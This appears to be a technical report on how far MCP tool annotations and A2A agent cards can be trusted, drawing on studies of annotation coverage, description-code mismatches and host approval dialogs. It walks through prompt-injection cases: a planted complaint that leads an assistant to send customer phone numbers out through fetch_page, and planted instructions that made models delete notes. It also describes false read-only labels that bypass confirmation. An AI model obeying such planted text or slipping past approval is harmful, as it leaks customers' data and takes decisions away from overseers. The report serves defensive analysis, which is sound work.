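A read-only tool doesn't modify data, but it may still disclose it. `find_customer` puts a person's address and purchase history into the model's context, where they can influence every later call. A tool that prints a server's settings may reveal the server's passwords.

Data can also leave the company through a read-only call. Suppose the assistant has a tool, `fetch_page`, that retrieves web pages. The model supplies the page's address and can add a customer's telephone number to the end of it. Whoever runs the website can then read the number in the server's log. `fetch_page` is still read-only in the ordinary sense, though hardly any tool that uses the web could count as read-only under the C# library's stricter definition.

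With a truthful `openWorldHint: true`, the host would at least know that `fetch_page` reaches outsiders. But the hint doesn't distinguish a tool that mostly brings in text an attacker may have written, such as a news reader with a fixed list of sources, from one that mostly sends data out, such as a tool that posts to a public status page. These risks need different precautions. Model Context Protocol (2026) discusses a separate `egressHint` for tools that can send data out and a `reversibleHint` that would cover cases like the flight.

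A truthful `openWorldHint: false` can also mislead. The customer database is a closed domain in the sense that `find_customer` contacts no outside system. But if the database stores complaints that customers submit through a web form, `find_customer` returns text written by strangers. A host that checks only the output of open-world tools for hostile instructions will miss any in that text.

### Why the risk belongs to the combination

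The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make data theft possible: an agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. Such theft works because language models follow instructions in the text they read and can't reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's.

With `find_customer` and `fetch_page`, the company's assistant meets all three conditions. Suppose an attacker submits a complaint containing an instruction to look up other customers and open a web address with their telephone numbers attached. When an employee asks for a summary of the complaint, the model reads the instruction and may follow it. If it does, it calls `find_customer` several times and then `fetch_page`. Both tools are read-only and carry truthful annotations, so the host shows no dialog. The attacker gets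 the telephone numbers even though nobody has deleted a record and the company's guarantee still holds.

Researchers have carried out an attack of this type using a malicious Google Calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. According to the Model Context Protocol blog's account of the attack, the risk is a property of the session rather than of any single server. If the company removed `fetch_page` and the assistant had no other way to send data out, `find_customer` would be much less dangerous, even though its annotations would not change.

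A certificate that promises to keep customer data inside the company therefore needs a condition about the whole session, such as:

```
fetch_page may go ahead = a person has approved it
                          OR the session has read no customer data
```

The host is well placed to evaluate this because it has handled every earlier call. It would have to keep a record of those calls itself, since the July revision removed sessions from the protocol. It would also need to know which tools return customer data, which none of the four annotations covers. A tool annotated as read-only and closed-world could return either medical records or the office's opening hours.

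### What would make "books travel" false?

If an agent card truthfully describes a skill as "Books travel", it is still hard to say what the publisher has ruled out. The description fits an agent that buys a useless flight, adds insurance nobody requested, sends the user's passport number to a hotel chain, or passes the whole task to another agent. It can also be true of an agent that finds no flight, because Google Cloud's reference presents a skill as something the agent is likely to succeed at, which allows for some failures.

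A safety property must rule out some possible sequence of events. "No invoice is paid twice" rules out any sequence with two payments for one invoice, and anyone with a complete record can check for a violation. A declaration such as "Books travel" rules out very little, perhaps only sequences in which the agent never books anything.

A more detailed prose description may still be ambiguous. "Books travel within your budget" sounds like a limit. The agent in the example had a budget of 1,500 euros and made bookings worth 1,600, but it then cancelled the hotel and the user paid only 900, so the publisher could argue that the agent had stayed within the budget. The rule "The agent never holds confirmed bookings worth more than the stated limit" would remove the ambiguity, because the agent broke it as soon as both bookings succeeded. A publisher would have to put such a rule in an extension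 to the card.

Delegation also hides intermediate steps. Trofimov and Novikov point out that `book_flight` is a single operation for the caller but a workflow for the provider. The same is true of a task that an orchestrator sends to a travel agent through A2A. If the task ends as "failed", the agent may already have bought a ticket, and the core agent card has no field where its publisher could declare which effects remain after a failure.

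### The proposals for richer annotations

MCP may later include some of the missing information about tools. In SEP-1913, Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI propose labels for the data that passes through a tool. A server could mark a result as sensitive, private, from the open world or possibly malicious, and could record its source. According to Model Context Protocol's summary of the proposal, the sensitivity level can rise but never fall during a session, and the record of sources keeps growing. If `find_customer` marked its results as private, the host could evaluate the condition on `fetch_page`.

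*added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, submitted by the developer kapil8811, is a trial version in Python. It includes labels for health, financial and login data, a component that applies a policy to them, and an example clinic with eight annotated tools. But even an honest publisher can't always supply the right label. The server behind `find_customer` may be able to label a complaint as coming from a web form but not detect that it contains an attack.

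SEP-1984 proposes a broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, commented on an early draft that he couldn't see exactly how the annotations would change a client's behavior.

Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, lists SEP-1862, SEP-1913 and SEP-1984 as drafts. The interest group behind the charter can recommend changes but not adopt them. None of the three drafts is among the accepted and final proposals in Model Context Protocol's index, whose newest entry is from 5 October 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), the next revision should appear on 30 March 2027. Proposals must normally be final two and a half months before a release, so by mid-January for this one.

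### Hint or contract?

The Model Context Protocol maintainers' blog post on annotations suggests asking, among other questions, whether a new field is a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and remains useful even if some servers get it wrong. If a field is valuable only when it is true, then according to the post its supporters are asking for a contract. The post recommends placing contracts in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime, where software can enforce them.

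The same field can be a hint or a contract, depending on its use. When a host uses `readOnlyHint` to sort a menu of tools, the field is a hint, because an error only puts a tool in the wrong place. In the company's certificate it is a contract, because one false value is enough to lose a customer's record.

Trofimov and Novikov also call for contracts, but they mean standard declarations of what a tool supports, such as retries with a key or holds that expire. They want hosts to distinguish properties that somebody has established from those that are assumed or unknown. With this vocabulary, the company could replace the demand "`pay_supplier` is idempotent" with "`pay_supplier` recognises repeated payments by their key". This is a much better demand, but even if the publisher declared the property, it would remain assumed until somebody established that the payment service works that way.

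## How often are the declarations present and accurate?

A host can use a declaration only if the publisher has filled it in, and the declaration can support a certificate only if it is also true. In 2026 several researchers counted how many MCP tools carry annotations, and others compared tools' prose descriptions with their code. All of this work concerns MCP. A2A requires agent cards to include the agent's description and skills, so the open question for them is mostly whether the contents are accurate.

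### Counting the annotations

MCP has an official public registry where publishers list their servers. Some entries name a package that users install and run on their own machines. Others give the address of a remote server that the publisher runs.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 of the registry's 7,258 active servers that ran locally and came from npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages. Afsar tried to start each server once, without supplying credentials or repairing anything. Of the 400, 195 completed the opening exchange with the test program, 150 failed to complete it, 53 needed credentials and 2 had unavailable packages. The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8 per cent had no annotations.

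Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. An earlier run found four servers with annotations on only some of their tools, so such servers probably exist but are rare. Developers therefore seem to decide once per server whether to annotate, which makes the 58.8 per cent figure less precise than a sample of 2,766 tools would normally give. The largest server had 300 tools, so one developer's choice could change the figure by 11 percentage points. Counted by server, 63 per cent had no annotations, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

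Trofimov and Novikov sent `tools/list` to all 9,234 servers that gave a remote address in a copy of the registry from 27 July 2026. Nearly half failed to connect, but 4,838 returned at least one tool. Of the 98,291 tools returned, only 26.0 per cent had no annotations.

Remote servers look far better than local ones partly because a single publisher, listed as `pipeworx-io`, supplied 45 per cent of the tools and filled in all four fields on every one. Without that publisher, the share of tools with no annotations rises to 47.2 per cent.

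A third count gave the worst result, with annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools. The tools came from 100 MCP servers that Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) selected for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* by ranking GitHub projects by stars and screening them by hand.

| Tools counted | Number of tools | No annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Random npm packages | 2,766 | 58.8% |
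| Remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| Remote servers without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| 100 popular GitHub servers | 1,856 | 82.5% |

The 26.0 per cent figure correctly describes the remote tools that anyone could reach that day. Leaving out the largest publisher gives 47.2 per cent, which is a better guide to how likely another publisher is to annotate, because the lower figure mostly reflects the largest publisher's habit.

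The GitHub result is harder to explain. Afsar also tested 24 hand-picked servers and found fewer unannotated tools among them (41.5 per cent), which Afsar attributes to reference servers being well annotated. Popular servers did much worse, though one might expect them to be well annotated too. Some of these projects may be older than the annotation fields, or the team may have collected its data before many developers had adopted the fields. The published figures don't show whether either explanation is correct.

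None of the counts includes servers that companies run internally, because these don't appear in a public registry. A company has the best grounds for trusting its own servers, so the counts omit the annotations it could most reasonably use.

### A filled field may be only a template

Each of the four fields can be true, false or missing, which gives 81 possible combinations. Trofimov and Novikov found 66 of them in use, but one combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) accounted for 39.9 per cent of all tools. That share falls to 7.3 per cent when the largest publisher is excluded, so about 35,000 of that publisher's 44,227 tools, or four in five, must have this combination.

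Those values may well be right, since a publisher that offers thousands of web lookups would have thousands of read-only, open-world tools. Trofimov and Novikov called none of the tools and draw no conclusions about anyone's intentions. The numbers would be the same whether the publisher had examined every tool or its software had assigned a default to each one.

Other publishers vary their annotations, though not by much. Among servers that have several tools and use annotations, 76.7 per cent have more than one combination of annotations. But on a typical server that uses annotations, the most common combination covers about four-fifths of the tools. Any of these studies would count the customer-records server as fully annotated, even though its developer copied the annotation of `find_customer` onto `merge_duplicates`.

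Many of the filled fields also give a host no information. Publishers have set `destructiveHint` on 65.8 per cent of the remote tools, but they also mark most of these tools read-only, which makes the field meaningless. The field is both set and meaningful on only 12.9 per cent of tools. Publishers declare 3.1 per cent of all tools destructive, which a host should assume anyway. They declare that the other 9.8 per cent may modify something but destroy nothing. Only this value can make a host less cautious, so its accuracy matters for these tools.

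Publishers do much better with the fields that software checks. Afsar found no invalid input schemas among the 2,766 tools. A broken schema tends to cause an error the first time somebody connects to the server, while a wrong annotation can stay in place for years without causing one. But only 234 of the 1,856 tools on the popular GitHub servers had an output schema, which lets a host validate a tool's results.

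The tools' written descriptions don't make up for missing annotations either. On the same servers, 65 per cent of descriptions gave only the tool's basic function, and just 7 per cent mentioned any security restriction or warning about misuse.

### Comparing descriptions with code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared tools' descriptions with what the code does. They use "description" to mean the text that a model sees, which is the tool's name, input schema and prose description. They did not examine the annotations.

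They call a tool inconsistent if

F_claimed ≠ F_actual  or  E_actual ⊄ E_claimed

where F stands for the tool's function and E for its effects on its surroundings. The part about effects works in one direction only. A tool may disclose an effect that it doesn't have, but it must not have an effect that it doesn't disclose. This is close to the idea of false reassurance. The part about function is broader, because a tool that promises to search local and cloud files but only searches local ones is inconsistent without being any more dangerous.

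The team extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description. A language model compared the other 17,030 descriptions with the code and found that 1,907 of them, or 11.2 per cent, were inconsistent with it. Thirty-five per cent of the servers had at least one inconsistent tool. When people rechecked 400 of the model's verdicts, they overturned 13.

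The most common problem, at 35.4 per cent of the cases, was a description that claimed more than the code could do. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8 per cent, or about 470 tools, which is 2.8 per cent of those compared. The true number may be higher, because the team counted each case only under its main problem, and a tool with a misdescribed function can also have undeclared side effects.

Whether an inconsistency matters depends on the property the certificate covers. The table below lists some real cases. The team didn't look at annotations, so the last column is an inference from the code they quote.

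| The description | The code | Would an annotation be false? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives local weather forecasts | Looks up exchange rates | No, `readOnlyHint: true` would still be correct |
| Runs database queries "safely" | Runs any query and saves the changes | Yes, if marked read-only |
| Sends a document to a service and returns its text | Also leaves files on the disk | Yes, if marked read-only |
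| Converts a local PDF file | Uploads the file to an outside service | Yes, if marked closed-world |
| Submits an order after the user approves | Submits it at once | No field covers this |
| Repeats a message | Adds a secret key to the reply | No field covers this |

The weather tool would fail every forecast request, but it couldn't delete a customer's record. The database tool could delete all of them.

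### Do the annotations match what tools do?

No published study seems to have run a large number of tools and checked their annotations against their effects. The closest is *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compared annotations with source code. In 5.4 per cent of its pairings of an application with a destructive tool, the tool was annotated as safe and its server enforced no confirmation. This is not quite a rate of false annotations, because the paper counts sending a message or moving money as destructive, whereas MCP's field covers only changes that overwrite or remove something. The 5.4 per cent could therefore include a payment tool correctly marked `destructiveHint: false` under MCP's definition.

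A tool's description and its annotations can be wrong separately, so the 11.2 per cent from the description study should not be used as an estimate for annotations. The exchange-rate tool has a wrong description but could have correct annotations. `merge_duplicates`, whose developer copied `readOnlyHint: true` by mistake, might have an accurate description, such as "Combines two entries and deletes the spare one", and would then count as consistent in the description study.

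Annotations could be more or less accurate than descriptions. Answering four yes-or-no questions correctly is easier than writing a complete paragraph. But a developer who tries out a tool with a model will often notice a bad description, because the model picks the wrong tool or sends the wrong arguments. A wrong annotation doesn't cause these errors, and it has no effect in a host that ignores annotations.

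The uneven distribution probably does carry over to annotations. Shi and colleagues found that about 8 per cent of servers (183) had three or more inconsistent tools each and together accounted for 60 per cent of all cases. On servers with several inconsistent tools, two-thirds of the cases were of that server's most common type. They suggest that developers reuse the same templates and habits for all the tools on a server. If annotation errors cluster in the same way, one false `readOnlyHint` is a good reason to distrust all the other annotations on that server.

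Connecting to more servers also raises the chance that at least one has an inconsistent tool. For five servers picked at random from this set, that chance is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88 per cent. Most of these inconsistencies would not break the guarantee about deleting records. But the company's certificate has to hold for every tool that the assistant calls without approval, so a low average error rate is little help if one of those tools is `merge_duplicates`.

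### How honest publishers get it wrong

Most of these errors can occur even when the publisher is honest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined the descriptions on 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,449, nearly a third, gave a wrong meaning for at least one parameter, and 3,093 failed to describe what a tool returns. They call the pattern "code-first, description-last", meaning that developers get the program working and treat its description as an afterthought.

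An incorrect parameter description can matter for safety. Suppose a tool's `limit` parameter sets how many old records to keep, but is described as the number to delete. A model asked to delete 10 of 1,000 records would set `limit` to 10 and delete 990. The annotation `destructiveHint: true` would be accurate, and an employee who saw the number 10 in the approval dialog would have no reason to object.

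Programming libraries also cause some errors. MCP's Python library can take a tool's description from the comment at the top of its function, and Shi and colleagues think some developers don't know this. If a developer omits the comment, the server offers the tool with no description, and if the comment is an old note to a colleague, the model receives that note as the description.

Developers may also leave out effects that they see as ordinary product features. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a weather tool that saves the requested city in a history, updates the user's profile and reports the request to an analytics service. Its developer may consider "gets the weather" a fair summary, and could mark the tool read-only in good faith.

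### How quickly descriptions go out of date

Outsiders cannot easily see how often publishers change their tools' code, but anyone can see how often they change their registry entries. A change may well correct an error, but it means that any earlier review examined a different text.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, using 120 saved copies that covered 19,099 servers. Within 30 days, 11.9 per cent of the entries had changed in some way. The description, which is at most 100 characters long, had changed in only 3.3 per cent.

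A simple calculation from the daily rate would give a much worse figure. On a typical day 1.47 per cent of entries changed. If each change fell on a random server, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36 per cent

which is three times the measured 11.9 per cent. The calculation fails because the same servers keep changing. About three-quarters of the servers never changed during the 89 days, while the most active 5 per cent made 61 per cent of the changes.

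Rechecking only the servers that change most often is a poor way to catch changed descriptions. When Bharti tested this on past data, rechecking the 5 per cent of servers with the most past changes caught only about 20 per cent of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Few servers had changed their description before, so there was little history to rank them by. About half of the description changes were on servers too new to have been in the ranking. New servers also change most, with at least three times as many changes per day in their first week as in their tenth.

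Reviews can also be out of date from the start. Bharti runs a scanner that judges registry descriptions, and 747 of its 18,543 current verdicts referred to text that the publisher had replaced. In 379 of these cases, the scanner was working from an old copy of the registry and judged text that the publisher had already replaced.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that 51.1 per cent of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description, packages or addresses between versions. Most servers in the registry had published only one version, so those that changed make up 21 per cent of all 21,643 servers. This is close to the quarter that changed in Bharti's data, but the match is only approximate because the two studies covered different periods and fields.

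Kraishan also found that 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these were surely routine moves, but a takeover would look the same in the registry. A certificate that identifies servers by their registry name may therefore now cover a program that nobody reviewed.

Neither researcher could see changes to the annotations, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records. A publisher can switch `readOnlyHint` from false to true, or add code that deletes data to a tool already marked read-only, without changing the registry entry. Comparing saved copies of each server's `tools/list` replies would reveal the switched annotation but not the added deletion.

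A user can keep the reviewed version of an installed package and compare it with the next one. Users can't do this with remote servers, whose share of the registry has grown. Afsar counted 7,057 remote-only servers on 14 July 2026 and 12,004 on 22 August. By the later date, they outnumbered package-only servers.

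## What do applications do with the declarations today?

A false annotation does harm only if a host acts on it, as the host in the customer-records example does. Most real hosts don't act on annotations. Many never ask the user about any tool, some ask about nearly every tool, and only a few let annotations affect whether they ask.

The most detailed evidence comes from Yao and colleagues, who read the source code of both servers and hosts. They assumed everyone involved was honest and checked whether, under default settings, a person has to approve a destructive call before it runs. They count a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

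### Two programs that could ask

MCP recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't specify which program has to ask them. The host can show a dialog before it forwards the call. The server can use *elicitation*, sending the host a question to show the user. MCP doesn't specify whether a server should proceed or refuse when the host doesn't support elicitation.

As a result, the server and the host may each leave it to the other to ask the user for confirmation. One server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default because its developers expect hosts to stop destructive calls. Another server has a tool that deletes an entire database. The tool asks the user for confirmation through elicitation, but if the host can't relay the question, it deletes the database anyway. By default, the coding assistant Cline and the chat application LibreChat neither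 relay such questions nor ask before calling a tool, so in either one the tool can delete a database without anyone's approval.

Yao and colleagues sorted destructive tools into five tiers by what the server does before it carries out a call:

| Tier | What the server does | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Never asks and doesn't annotate the tool as destructive | 70% |
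| T1 | Annotates the tool as destructive but never asks | 20% |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise proceeds | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has agreed | 0.5% |

An estimated 90 per cent of destructive tools (95 per cent confidence interval 82 to 95) are therefore in T0 or T1, with no server-side confirmation. The split between these two tiers is much less certain, since T0 alone could be from 43 to 88 per cent. A T2 tool might not run until the call includes `confirm=true`, but the model writes the arguments and can add this without anyone's approval.

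The sample of 1,000 code repositories from MCP's official registry consisted of the 200 with the most stars and 800 picked at random from the rest. A program searched them for tools that looked destructive. Two language models from different companies then labelled 366 of these tools, and a third model settled their disagreements, which left 269 destructive tools. Two people labelled 60 of the tools independently and agreed with the models on the tier of 58. However, the models called a few tools destructive when the people considered the tools' actions reversible or harmless.

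The search program was less reliable. The team listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and found that the program had failed to flag 83 per cent of the destructive ones. The shares in the table include a correction for these missed tools.

Elicitation is rare and often fails to protect the user even where a server uses it. In the whole sample, 168 tools in 19 repositories request the user's confirmation by default before doing something destructive. If the host can't relay the request, 30 of these tools proceed, 100 accept confirmation from the model instead, and only 38 block the action.

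### Most hosts don't ask

On the host side, the study covers 41 popular open-source projects, of which 25 are finished applications and 16 are software development kits (SDKs), libraries that developers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced how a fresh installation of each handles an ordinary MCP call. A second agent, from another company, repeated this for 20 hosts and reached the same result every time.

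| Default before an ordinary MCP call | Applications | SDKs |
|---|---|---|
| The host asks the user | 7 | 0 |
| Annotations decide whether it asks | 1 | 0 |
| A language model judges the call | 1 | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

A company that builds its assistant with one of these SDKs gets no approval dialog unless its engineers add one. Seven of the SDKs have an approval option that is off by default, and five others let developers insert their own check before a call. The remaining four offer neither.

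The seven applications that ask include Gemini CLI, Zed and VS Code. VS Code makes an exception for tools marked read-only and for servers that run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach.

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding assistant for the command line, is the one host that decides from annotations. Its rule amounts to:

```
call may skip the dialog = (annotated read-only AND not destructive)
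                           OR (annotated non-destructive AND closed-world)
```

This rule handles the non-refundable flight better than a warning only for destructive tools would. An honest publisher can mark `book_flight` as non-destructive, but the tool isn't closed-world because it deals with an outside airline, so Codex CLI asks the user before buying the ticket.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex always requires approval for a tool marked destructive, even if the tool is also marked read-only. This differs from MCP's definitions, which let a host ignore `destructiveHint` on a read-only tool. Codex's rule is safer, since at least one of the two values must be wrong.

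Whether a dialog appears for `merge_duplicates` depends on the host. If its developer copied both `readOnlyHint: true` and `destructiveHint: false` from `find_customer`, Codex CLI would skip the dialog because of these values, and so would VS Code with the defaults that Yao and colleagues traced. Zed would show a dialog despite the incorrect annotations, and Cline would show none even if the annotations were correct.

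Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, looked for approval steps in a much larger set of 1,723 open-source MCP applications on GitHub. They found that 37.2 per cent block each call until the user decides whether to allow it. Users can enable or disable servers or tools in advance in 77.2 per cent, but an enabled tool can then run without asking again unless the application also has an approval step. One in five applications had neither control, and 90.8 per cent had logging.

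A language model did most of the labelling here too, and 96.5 per cent of its labels matched human checks in a sample of 30 applications. A more important difference from the smaller study is that Majeed and colleagues recorded whether an application's code contains an approval step, not whether the step is active in a fresh installation. They list the desktop assistant 5ire, for instance, as asking before each tool call, but Yao and colleagues found no approval step in its default setup. The software may also have changed between the two studies. Either way, 37.2 per cent probably overestimates the share of these applications that ask by default.

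The Model Context Protocol's maintainers describe similar practices in their March 2026 blog post. They name confirmation prompts as the most common use of annotations, but add that most clients still treat installation as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions. At that time, no client let users filter tools by their annotations or showed the annotations in its approval dialogs. An employee asked to approve `merge_duplicates` would therefore not have seen that its publisher called it read-only, a label that might have made the employee suspicious.

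The post attributes the uneven use partly to differences among MCP's users. Developers of autonomous agents see dialogs as friction and rely on sandboxes, so they barely notice annotations. Businesses want more annotations than the protocol has.

### What the vendors' documentation promises

VS Code's exception for read-only tools may not last. *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* describes two ways of running an agent session in VS Code, the older Local harness and the Copilot harness that replaces it. In the Local harness, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, `readOnlyHint` affects whether the user sees a dialog before a call, and `openWorldHint` affects whether the user must confirm the tool's result. In the Copilot harness, approval depends on the session's permissions, the organisation's policy and earlier approvals. The documentation warns server developers not to assume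 that `readOnlyHint` bypasses approval, because annotations describe behaviour and don't grant permission.

ChatGPT, whose code is not public, has used annotations more directly. In June 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* said that ChatGPT respects `readOnlyHint`, treats every tool without it as one that writes, and asks by default before a write. This is close to the condition in the company's certificate. By November, OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* said that the decision depends on the app's permissions and the action's context and potential impact. ChatGPT may now block an especially risky action without offering it for approval. Annotations may still influence the decision, but an outsider can no longer tell from the annotation alone whether a dialog will appear.

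According to the same help page, once an administrator has approved a server for a company's workspace, ChatGPT keeps a snapshot of the server's tools and inputs, and changes to these take effect only after an administrator has reviewed them. However, the publisher of a remote server can still change the program behind an existing tool without this review.

Codex has two further settings that depend on what a publisher declares. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists an option to block an app's tools that advertise `destructive_hint = true`. As described, the option blocks tools that publishers label destructive, but not destructive tools with no annotations. Users can also send approval requests to a reviewer agent instead of answering them themselves. The reviewer sees only actions that already need approval, so if a false annotation lets `merge_duplicates` run without an approval dialog,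 the reviewer won't see it either.

Vendors may also define the fields differently from the protocol. In its guidance, OpenAI asks server developers to set `destructiveHint: true` on tools whose outcomes are irreversible or difficult to reverse. `book_flight` is destructive by that definition, but an honest publisher could mark it non-destructive under MCP's own. A publisher who serves the same annotations to every host can follow only one of these definitions. The same guidance states that annotations don't replace confirmation in the server, which most servers don't have.

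### A correct annotation that stopped nothing

Yao and colleagues also ran seven of the hosts against a small test server that stores notes. In one version of the server, an annotation was the only safeguard on the deletion tool. When the user asked for an old draft to be deleted, the coding assistant opencode and four SDKs deleted it without showing a dialog. In interactive sessions, Codex CLI and another coding assistant, Crush, did show a dialog, and cancelling it prevented the call.

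The team then tested whether an outsider could cause a deletion. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete one of them, but the returned list included a planted instruction to delete another. The team ran this task in the four SDKs with five inexpensive models. One model never deleted the extra note, while the other four deleted it in 479 of their 960 runs, about half.

When the annotation was the only safeguard, all 180 attempts to delete the extra note succeeded. The SDKs didn't read the annotation, so its accuracy made no difference. In another version, the server required a confirmation flag in the call. Even when the planted text didn't mention the flag, the models supplied it and completed the deletion in 127 of 169 attempts.

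With the annotation-only server, the four susceptible models each attempted the deletion in between 8 and 80 of 80 runs. The overall rate of one half therefore depends on which models the team chose, and stronger models might attempt it less often. But nothing in these SDKs would have stopped the deletion if a model followed the planted instruction.

### What if every host used the annotations?

To estimate how often nobody has to approve a destructive call, Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. They weighted the tools so that the sample represented all the tools the search program had flagged. They counted a pair as unapproved if the application doesn't ask the user for approval and the server neither asks nor refuses.

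Under current defaults, 60.7 per cent of the pairs are unapproved. This is close to the share of applications with no approval step (16 of 25, or 64 per cent) because servers rarely request approval. The figure therefore depends heavily on which applications are included. It fell to 47.5 per cent when the team added seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor. This drop implies that almost no pair with these seven is unapproved, but the team couldn't read their code and relied on the vendors' documentation.

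The team then recalculated the unapproved share under a rule that requires every host to request approval before a call unless the tool is annotated read-only or non-destructive. A tool with no annotations would trigger an approval dialog, as MCP's defaults imply. The unapproved share would fall from 60.7 to 5.4 per cent.

The remaining cases are destructive tools, such as `merge_duplicates`, that are annotated as safe and whose servers don't request confirmation either. The figure is the same for the 25 applications as for all 41 hosts because, once every host follows the same rule, it depends only on the tools' annotations and the servers' own checks.

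This estimate leaves out the many destructive tools that the search program failed to flag. With those included, the figure for all hosts is at least 10.6 per cent. It could be higher, because the team had no annotation data for tools that the program hadn't found at all and assumed they were unannotated. Any of them annotated as safe would skip the dialog and add to the total.

The study compares this rule with two other changes. The table gives the results for the 25 applications, and its last column covers tools that the search program flagged but the labellers judged non-destructive.

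| Change | Destructive: runs unapproved | Destructive: server refuses | Not destructive: user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the tool is annotated as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Having every host relay elicitation requests would help little because so few tools use them. If every destructive tool required an answer from a person, no call would run unapproved, but most would fail because most hosts can't relay the question. Some would fail even after the user had agreed in the host's own dialog, because the server can't detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest that MCP let a host declare that it obtains human approval, though the server would have to rely on the declaration being true.

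### The cost in dialogs

Under the annotation rule, users would see a dialog for 82.6 per cent of the pairs whose tool isn't destructive, up from 32.5 per cent today. Much of the increase comes from hosts that currently never show one. The rule omits the dialog only when a publisher has declared a tool safe, and many publishers declare nothing.

These percentages don't show how many dialogs a person would see in a day, because the study counts pairs without weighting them by how often an assistant calls the tool or how many people use the application. The 82.6 per cent also covers only harmless tools that the search program had flagged as potentially dangerous. It leaves out most ordinary lookup tools, which publishers may mark read-only more often.

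A host could also ignore annotations and ask before every call, as Zed does, so that no destructive call would run unapproved. By comparison, the annotation rule would spare users about 17 per cent of the dialogs for harmless tools in this group, but at least 5.4 per cent of destructive tools would run without approval. Adopting the rule would therefore make Zed's users less safe, though it would be a large improvement for Cline, which doesn't ask at all.

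Asking more often doesn't guarantee people will pay attention. Yao and colleagues measured whether a person has to decide, not whether that person reads the dialog first. Some of the calls that the study counts as approved may therefore get no real review.

The team also mentions a stricter version of the rule that lets only tools marked read-only skip the dialog. Users would see more dialogs, but tools that wrongly claim to be non-destructive would no longer skip them. `merge_duplicates` would still skip the dialog, because its developer set `readOnlyHint` to true.

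## What can a dishonest publisher achieve?

The developer of `merge_duplicates` copied an annotation and forgot to change it. A dishonest publisher could write the same annotation on purpose, and the host would receive an identical message. If errors are accidents, a low error rate across many servers suggests that the next tool's annotations are probably correct. A company can learn less from accuracy figures when a publisher is dishonest, because the publisher picks a tool where it benefits from false reassurance and can make that tool behave well while anybody is testing it.

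A dishonest publisher can declare a destructive tool read-only, overstate or hide an agent's skills, or change a tool or agent after someone has approved it. These acts influence different decisions and defeat different tests among the five that a statement should pass before a certificate depends on it.

### Calling a destructive tool read-only

A false `readOnlyHint: true` influences whether a person sees a call before it runs. The Model Context Protocol blog gives the example of a server that declares a tool read-only but deletes the user's files. The false annotation is as definite in meaning as an honest one, but it fails the test of an accountable checker because only the dishonest publisher has reviewed it. The falsehood can also go unnoticed because the server writes the reply to the call.

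Of the 41 hosts that Yao and colleagues examined, only Codex CLI and VS Code would skip the confirmation dialog if a publisher falsely marked a destructive tool as read-only and non-destructive. The false values might also influence Qwen Code, where a language model judges each call.

Lying would help a dishonest publisher more if every host asked for approval before running any tool not annotated as safe. The team estimates that only 5.4 per cent of pairs would then run without approval, but this assumes that servers' annotations are true. A dishonest publisher could use the same two values to avoid the approval dialog in all 41 hosts.

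The publisher's gain is less obvious. If the company has given a tool server the password to its customer database, the publisher can delete records without waiting for the assistant to call a tool. A package on an employee's computer can likewise do damage as soon as it starts, unless a sandbox restricts it. The false annotation mainly helps the publisher get things that only a call can provide, such as the customer details that a model puts into the arguments.

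A false read-only label could also help a publisher who doesn't want to steal anything. Confirmation dialogs annoy users, so a company that sells a tool has a commercial reason to mark it read-only even when the tool makes changes. No study seems to have measured how often this happens.

A dishonest publisher gains less from lying in the other fields. A service that charges for each call could declare a tool idempotent and collect a second fee whenever a host retries after a lost reply. A publisher could also falsely set `openWorldHint: false` to avoid the closer check that a careful host gives to outside text.

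### Winning a task with a false card

An agent card influences which agent receives a task and the user data that comes with it. The orchestrator chooses an agent before that agent has done anything, so it can't base the choice on behaviour. A dishonest publisher can overstate a skill to win a task that another agent would do better. It can also hide a skill that would lead an orchestrator to reject the agent, such as a notebook agent's ability to send the user's notes to an advertiser.

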